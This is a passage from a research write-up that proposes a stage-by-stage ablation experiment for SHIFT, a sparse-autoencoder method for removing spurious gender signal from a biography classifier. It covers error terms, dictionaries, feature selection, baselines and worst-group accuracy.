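The existing studies differ in model, layer, data, labels and the amount of tuning, so they can't show which stage causes the most loss. A better comparison could follow Wang and colleagues, who grouped their SAEs so that they could vary one design choice while holding others fixed.

An experiment on SHIFT could do the same with one language model, one layer and the biography data. It would start from the full method, including retraining, and change one stage at a time:

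| Stage | Versions to compare | What a difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| Error term | keep ε, or drop it | whether gender information escapes in the error |
| Dictionary | trained, random directions, or random response patterns, all of equal size | how much the learned features contribute |
| Selection | effect on the ambiguous labels, or effect on gender labels | the cost of having no gender labels |
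| Reading | a person told about gender, a person not told, or a random choice of equally many candidates | the value of judgement and of prior knowledge |
| Removal | original head, new offset only, or fully retrained head | whether the ablation misplaced the offset or removed information |

Dropping the error ε also damages the activation, so the comparison needs a further check. A researcher could train separate gender probes on the activation, the reconstruction and the error, using labelled data kept apart from the final test. If the probe on the error alone did well, the error would be carrying gender information outside the sparse features.

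Word deletion, CBP and dense probes should run at the same layer. Every method should have the same number of settings to try and the same data for choosing among them. Versions that use gender labels should count as skylines, not competitors. The main score should be worst-group accuracy, averaged over several random seeds.

Changing one stage at a time can miss interactions between stages. For example, feature splitting is harmful mainly when features are selected with a fixed threshold, so a wider dictionary might perform badly with one selection rule and well with another. The researchers should also test the most important pairs of changes together.

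If word deletion still did as well as SHIFT after every stage was improved, the likely cause would be the task itself. The experiment would then need to be repeated on a second dataset whose unwanted signal doesn't depend on particular words, such as the one about the diamond and the camera.
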